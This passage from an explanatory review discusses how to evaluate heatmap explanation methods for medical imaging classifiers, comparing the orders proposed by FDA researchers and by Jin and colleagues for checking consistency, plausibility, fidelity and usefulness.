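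Constraining the map raised the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on object-only images changed the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried five values of λ for each objective and reported the one with the highest accuracy on those same test images. Choosing the best of five would tend to produce a small gain by chance.

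They also showed the networks the object alone and the shortcut alone. Object-only training made the networks rely more on the object and less on the patch or background. The map constraints had a smaller and less regular effect. No objective worked reliably against the tint, which covers the object as well as the background, so cutting the object out doesn't remove it.

### How a map can improve without the model

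Dembinsky and colleagues calculated the maps from plain gradients during training. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also rely on gradients, but it was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. These three methods perturb the input, which is closer to a direct test of what the network uses.

A small example shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose a network reads the brightness p of a corner patch and the brightness o of the object, both between 0 and 1, and its score is

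5 × min(10p, 1) + 0.1 × o

If p and o are both 0.5, the score is 5.05. A small change in the patch has no effect because 10p is well above 1, so the gradient for the patch is 0. The gradient for the object is 0.1. The normalised gradient map therefore places all the importance on the object, and the invariance penalty is 0. But blacking out the patch reduces the score by 5, while blacking out the object reduces it by only 0.05, so an occlusion map would assign 99% of the importance to the patch.

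A network could therefore satisfy the penalty by making its response to the shortcut flat at typical values, while still using the shortcut to decide. The study doesn't establish whether its networks did this, but the weak improvement under occlusion and the small gain in accuracy are what one would expect if some of them did.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested fidelity by replacing pixels in order of importance and recording when the network's prediction changed. Fidelity didn't rise and fall with either plausibility or accuracy. On images with the strongest background shortcut, object-only training improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the object, yet fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest patch shortcut, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance on the object and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. The researchers suggest that in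 the second case the maps shifted towards the object more than the network's reliance on it increased.

Part of the drop after object-only training might come from the test, which replaces pixels with the average colour. The network was trained on images whose backgrounds were filled with that colour, so its prediction may take longer to change as pixels are replaced. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding random noise to the pixels instead led to similar conclusions.

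So the map constraints mainly changed the maps, whereas training on object-only images mainly changed the model. The experiment used small artificial images, and the researchers knew exactly what the shortcut was. Object-only training would be harder to apply to X-rays, because a radiologist may need to see the tissue around a lesion to judge it, and an image of the lesion alone would leave that tissue out.

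### Training for plausibility and checking consistency

The study of artificial shortcuts didn't measure consistency, so it can't show whether the more plausible maps were also steadier.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, come closer. They trained three types of convolutional network to detect computer-generated faces, fake irises presented to eye scanners, and abnormalities in chest X-rays. For faces and irises, ordinary volunteers marked the regions that supported their judgement. For the X-rays, the researchers used records of where doctors looked. The loss combines classification with the difference between the network's class activation map and the human map:

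loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × map difference

Boyd and colleagues trained each network ten times and report that its maps were closer to the human ones and more consistent across training runs. This result does not show that the maps stay consistent when the image changes.

The two improvements are also related, because training pulls every run's maps towards the same human maps. If each run's IoU with the annotation rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lowest possible IoU between any two runs' maps would rise from 0 to 0.6, by the triangle inequality. Boyd and colleagues didn't use IoU, so this exact limit doesn't apply to their results, but maps that move closer to a common target generally move closer to one another.

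The added loss doesn't guarantee that maps stay consistent under noise, because it compares them with annotations only on the training images. A network could produce plausible maps for clean X-rays but implausible ones for noisier X-rays taken at a lower dose. Either study could check this with fairly little extra work by altering the test images and scoring the maps again.

The evidence that the networks changed along with their maps is better here, because the guided networks generalised better to new data in all three tasks. To match the guided network, an ordinary one needed 6.1 times as much new training data for chest X-rays and 2.4 times as much for irises.

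Using class activation maps may have helped, because in networks of this kind the class score is the average of the map over all its cells, plus a constant. Training that moves the map therefore also moves where in the final grid the score comes from, whereas the gradient in the patch example could be zero at the place that decided the answer. But after many layers, a cell at the lung's position can contain information from much of the rest of the image, including a label in the corner, so the map can mark the lung even if the network also used other parts of the image.

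## Which check should come first

*Evaluating Explainability* proposes testing heatmap methods for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. A method has to pass each check before it moves on to the next.

### The argument for starting with consistency

The FDA researchers give a reason for each step:

1. Consistency comes first because nobody can rely on a method whose explanations shift a long way when the image changes in some small, unimportant respect.
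2. Plausibility comes next because an explanation that experts don't recognise "may lack meaningful insight", however closely it reflects the model.
3. Fidelity follows because a plausible explanation can still mislead if it misrepresents how the model reached its decision.
4. Usefulness comes last because only a study with medical professionals can measure it. Evaluators can run the other checks on data they already have, so weeding out poor methods early saves experts' time.

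Saving experts' time is a good reason to test usefulness last, but it doesn't settle the order of the other checks. The reasons given for consistency, plausibility and fidelity mostly explain why a method needs each property, not when to test for it. A method that needs all three has to pass every one of those checks, whatever their order.

The FDA researchers let whoever applies the framework set the pass marks for all four criteria, and accept that some tasks may need high consistency and others better fidelity. They also propose that each method come with a scorecard explaining what each criterion means and how much weight it carries. They state in the article that it does not represent the FDA's views or policy, so the order is a proposal by four scientists and not a regulatory requirement.

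### When the order changes the result

If an evaluator fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps every method that meets them, the order of the checks changes the total work but not which methods survive. Suppose there are 12 methods, half of them pass each check, and checking one method takes 1 unit of work for consistency and 20 for plausibility. Checking consistency first takes 12 units for consistency and 6 × 20 = 120 for plausibility, or 132 in total. Checking plausibility first takes 12 × 20 = 240 units for plausibility and 6 for consistency, or 246 in total.

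The first check should be the one with the lower ratio of effort to share of methods rejected, because that order takes less total effort. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for consistency and 20/0.5 = 40 for plausibility, so consistency should come first unless it rejects fewer than one method in 40.

However, checking plausibility doesn't usually take a fixed amount of work per method, because experts outline each image once and the same outlines serve every method. If the outlines take 240 units of work and scoring maps against them takes almost none, starting with consistency takes 12 + 240 = 252 units and starting with plausibility takes 240 + 6 = 246. Even one surviving method needs the full set of outlines, so checking consistency first saves the experts' time only if every method fails that check.

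Plausibility may well be the faster check if the outlines already exist, since it needs one map per image while consistency needs another for every altered copy. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, timed 16 heatmap methods on three-dimensional brain scans. Grad-CAM took 0.7 seconds per map and LIME took about seven and a half minutes. A consistency check on LIME would take more than six hours per scan with 50 altered copies, the number Xu-Darme and colleagues used for photographs.

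If nobody has drawn the outlines yet, the argument about effort favours a different change to the proposed order, with fidelity checked before plausibility. Randomising a model's weights or deleting parts of the image tests fidelity without any annotation.

The order can affect which method wins if the evaluator keeps the best few at each step instead of applying pass marks. That is tempting when no pass marks exist. Take four methods with these scores:

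| Method | Consistency | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.85 |

If the evaluator keeps the two most consistent methods, A and B remain, and B wins on plausibility. If the evaluator keeps the two most plausible methods, C and D remain, and C wins on consistency. The first check counts for more because a method that does badly on it is eliminated before the second. Pass marks of 0.65 for consistency and 0.5 for plausibility would leave only C in either order. Raising the consistency mark to 0.85 would leave no methods, whereas a ranking always selects one, even if none is good enough to use.

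Order also matters when a developer adjusts a failing method instead of dropping it. If the lesions are small, widening the map to pass the consistency check might make it fail the plausibility check, and narrowing it again would undo the gain in consistency. Each adjustment means repeating the earlier checks, so the developer can no longer run each check once in order.

### What the early checks can throw away

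A consistency check can reject a map for correctly showing that the model is unstable. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6 on every criterion. The earlier classifier switches between two lesions, so its faithful map has a consistency of 0 and fails the first check. The map that marks both lesions every time passes the first two checks but fails the third, with a fidelity of 0.5, so both maps are rejected.

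Defenders of the framework can reply that this is the right result, because clinicians shouldn't depend on a classifier that uses different evidence when an image is slightly grainier, and no heatmap will make it safe. This reply is convincing as long as the evaluator recognises that every method may have failed because of the model. An evaluator who ranks the methods instead would choose the map that marks both lesions, which hides the model's instability.

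The scorecard could help here because the FDA researchers want it to record any assumption a method depends on, such as a stable underlying model. An evaluator could test that assumption before comparing maps by hiding regions of the original and altered images and checking whether the same regions matter to the model in both. Another option is to measure consistency with Local Surrogate Stability, but that is close to a fidelity test, so using it would partly mean checking fidelity first.

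Checking plausibility before fidelity creates a different problem, because it can reject a faithful method before its fidelity is tested. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map of this classifier would score badly against outlines of tumours. The FDA researchers conclude that evaluators should assess plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a method to pass one check before it reaches the other.

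The best defence of the framework is that it was designed for explanations shown to clinicians, not for debugging. A developer should have found the shortcut long before this stage, and a radiologist gains little from repeatedly seeing a hot spot on a patient's details. But when a map fails the plausibility check, the evaluator rejects only the explanation method. The flawed classifier remains, and the evaluator will look for another method whose maps mark the tumour.

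*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, considers a plausible but unfaithful map more worrying than a faithful but implausible one, because nobody can tell by looking at it that it is unfaithful. One of the neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues interviewed made a related point, saying that if shown that a prediction was based on areas outside the tumour, they would not trust the system but would be "very reassured that the system is telling me that".

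A later fidelity check may still reject the replacement map, but the evaluator then learns that no method passes after discarding the maps that showed why. Fidelity tests often disagree, so the check may well miss the problem, in which case a misleading map reaches the clinic. The remedy is to measure the fidelity of the methods that fail on plausibility too, and to investigate the model whenever a map is faithful but implausible.

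A dummy map, such as a fixed blob in the centre of every image, can also do well on the first two checks. If each check has a fixed pass mark, the dummy will still fail the third check, fidelity, so the only loss is some wasted effort. But if each check keeps only the top-ranked methods, the dummy could displace a real method because it is perfectly consistent, before anyone tests fidelity.

Whether the fidelity check exposes the dummy also depends on the test. Ayyar and colleagues measured how much faster the class score falls when they delete a map's highest-ranked pixels first rather than its lowest-ranked ones. On ordinary photographs, the central blob scored 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 8.33 for their own RFEM-Class. On MexCulture and SALICON, the blob outscored one of the five existing methods, although scores varied widely between images. The blob scores as well as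 it does because the main object is usually in the middle, so deleting the middle lowers the class score. Randomising the weights would expose the blob immediately, and this test could easily come first.

### Fidelity before plausibility

Jin and colleagues propose a rival order for medical images, based on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, their own pilot experiments and earlier literature. They list five guidelines:

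1. **Understandability.** Clinicians can follow the explanation without technical knowledge.
2. **Clinical relevance.** The explanation fits the way clinicians reason about a case.
3. **Truthfulness.** The explanation reflects how the model reached its decision.
4. **Informative plausibility.** Clinicians can use the plausibility of an explanation to judge whether the model's answer is right.
5. **Computational efficiency.** The explanation arrives quickly enough for the task.

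The first two guidelines help a developer choose a form of explanation, such as a heatmap or a set of similar cases, before comparing particular methods. A few conversations with clinicians, perhaps with rough sketches, may be enough to make that choice. The FDA researchers leave these questions until their final check, so a team could spend months finding a consistent, plausible and faithful heatmap method and then learn that clinicians wanted a different form of explanation. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study understood heatmaps but found them only partly relevant, because a heatmap marks the regions that influenced the model's output without describing which features in them mattered.

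Jin and colleagues call truthfulness the "gatekeeper" of informative plausibility. Clinicians tend to doubt the model when its explanation looks odd and trust it when the explanation looks sensible. Both reactions make sense only if the explanation is accurate. Otherwise, clinicians may reject a correct answer because the heatmap looks odd, or accept a wrong one because it looks convincing. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) also treats faithfulness as a prerequisite.

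Jin and colleagues want a method whose maps look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. Plausibility on its own is not one of the guidelines, and they warn that choosing a method only for its plausibility could be dangerous. They don't require an explanation to agree with what doctors already know, since a truthful one might reveal a flaw in the model or a new sign of disease.

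The FDA researchers object that most of these measures involve people, which makes evaluation more expensive. This objection is only partly fair, because Jin and colleagues measured truthfulness and speed entirely by computer and scored plausibility against existing or easily drawn annotations. They say developers need to assess understandability and relevance only once, at the start of a project, and can sometimes rely on published user studies.

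A more serious gap is that the guidelines omit consistency. Jin and colleagues recommend testing truthfulness on several separately trained models, but this doesn't show whether a map stays much the same when the image has a little extra noise.

### How the guidelines worked in practice

Jin and colleagues applied their guidelines to 16 heatmap methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and detecting tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. They trained five networks for each task. They tested truthfulness mainly by deletion and scored the improvement over deleting regions in random order, so 0 means no better than chance. To measure plausibility, they calculated the share of each map's score that fell inside the annotated region, giving more weight to the types of scan the model relied on most.

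The table shows seven of the methods on the brain tumour task, including the five with the highest truthfulness. Shapley value sampling works on the same principle as SHAP. The plausibility scores are medians.

| Method | Truthfulness | Plausibility, correct predictions | Plausibility, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
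| LIME | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

A plausibility pass mark of 0.7 would keep DeepLIFT and reject LIME, although LIME scored about three times as high on truthfulness. It would also reject occlusion, whose plausibility differed most between correct and wrong predictions. Guided Grad-CAM would pass easily, but its maps looked almost as plausible when the network was wrong as when it was right, so they would hardly have helped clinicians spot mistakes.

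The results don't entirely support starting with truthfulness either. Six of the 16 methods had significantly higher plausibility for correct predictions, but none of the five most truthful methods was among them. An evaluator who kept only those five would have discarded every method that showed signs of being informative. This evidence is weak because the networks were right about 89% of the time, which left few wrong predictions to study. Some of the difference also came from tumour grade. When Jin and colleagues analysed the two grades separately, only occlusion and one similar method still showed a significant difference, and only for tumours that the network had classified as high-grade.

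Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM ranked highest for truthfulness here, yet both failed the weight-randomisation test in the original study by Adebayo and colleagues. An evaluator who starts with fidelity might therefore keep or reject both methods depending on which test they choose.

The results didn't carry over to the knee scans, where all the methods tested scored between −0.05 and 0 on deletion, no better than chance. A method's rank on one task also didn't reliably predict its rank on the other, so a fidelity result for one task can't replace testing on the next.

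Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods was suitable for clinical use. This conclusion was partly a matter of judgement because, like the FDA researchers, they had no numerical pass mark for truthfulness. On informative plausibility, they rejected even the methods whose scores differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions, because the scores still overlapped too much for a clinician to tell the two kinds of prediction apart.

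### Other proposed orders

Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility metrics "should take precedence" over the alternatives because people have to interpret the maps. They add that these metrics still provide insight into the model's decision-making. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the weaker claim that plausibility is as important as faithfulness.

Neither reason for putting plausibility first is very strong. If the aim is for people to understand the map, testing their understanding is more direct than comparing the map with a record of gaze. A map can match human gaze quite well without helping anyone understand the model, as the central blob does.

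If experts rate the maps directly, the outcome may also depend on which experts take part. In Jin and colleagues' study, neurosurgeons' agreement about the quality of heatmaps was 0.528 on a standard measure, below the usual minimum of 0.667. If these ratings came first, the least reliable measurement would determine which methods are tested further.

*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* reports on a framework that Savage and colleagues published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026. The framework starts with technical robustness, followed by matching the explanation to the clinical task and adapting it to its users. Technical robustness probably includes fidelity here, because the report warns about persuasive explanations that fail sanity checks, a term that usually refers to tests such as weight randomisation. That would make the framework closer to Jin and colleagues'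 order. If "robustness" means only consistency, the framework is closer to the FDA researchers' order.

### Choosing an order for the purpose

A developer debugging a model should check fidelity first, because an inaccurate map could lead them to look for a fault that doesn't exist. Consistency can come next, but the developer should investigate a map that fails rather than reject it automatically, because the model itself may be unstable. Plausibility is most useful at the end, for deciding which maps to look at. A faithful map that highlights a label or ruler in the image is what the developer hopes to find, so rejecting implausible maps would discard the most valuable results.

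Some faults won't appear in any one part of the heatmap. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* mentions mammography models that learned image characteristics specific to one manufacturer's equipment. If these characteristics are spread over the whole picture, the hottest region could still fall on the lesion. Testing the model on another manufacturer's images would be a better way to find this kind of fault than checking the heatmap in any order.

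Regulators have a different problem, because they usually see a method after the manufacturer has chosen it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of more than 100 studies, warns that a method useful for debugging may not be enough for regulatory approval. It urges researchers to use fidelity measures and tests at several hospitals instead of asking whether a heatmap looks reasonable.

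For a regulator, the pass marks matter more than the order of the checks. If a manufacturer must set and justify the marks before testing, and report all the scores even after a failure, the order affects only the manufacturer's costs. The manufacturer should also disclose how many methods it tried. If 12 worthless methods each have an independent 5% chance of passing a check by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Fidelity is still a sensible first check, because there is little reason to pay for outlines or a clinical trial if the map doesn't describe the device. A trial of usefulness can come last, as the FDA researchers propose.

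If clinicians will see the maps during their work, the first check should be whether they want heatmaps. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps harder to understand than plain bounding boxes, and 42% strongly disagreed that a heatmap made diagnosis faster. Speed is also worth checking early because one run is enough to measure it. Shapley value sampling, for example, takes about 37 minutes for a brain scan.

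Fidelity should come next, then consistency, because a clinician who sees the highlighted region jump between two nearly identical scans won't know which map to believe. The evaluator can then test whether plausibility helps separate right answers from wrong ones. High average plausibility is not enough, and may even be a bad sign if it is just as high when the model is wrong. Even an informative map needs a trial with users, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study often followed a biased model despite seeing heatmaps that should have made them doubt it.

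When two explanation methods disagree about a scan, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists not to pick the one that matches their intuition, because doing so introduces confirmation bias. An evaluator who selects methods by plausibility before testing fidelity makes the same choice for the radiologist, who never sees the conflicting explanation.
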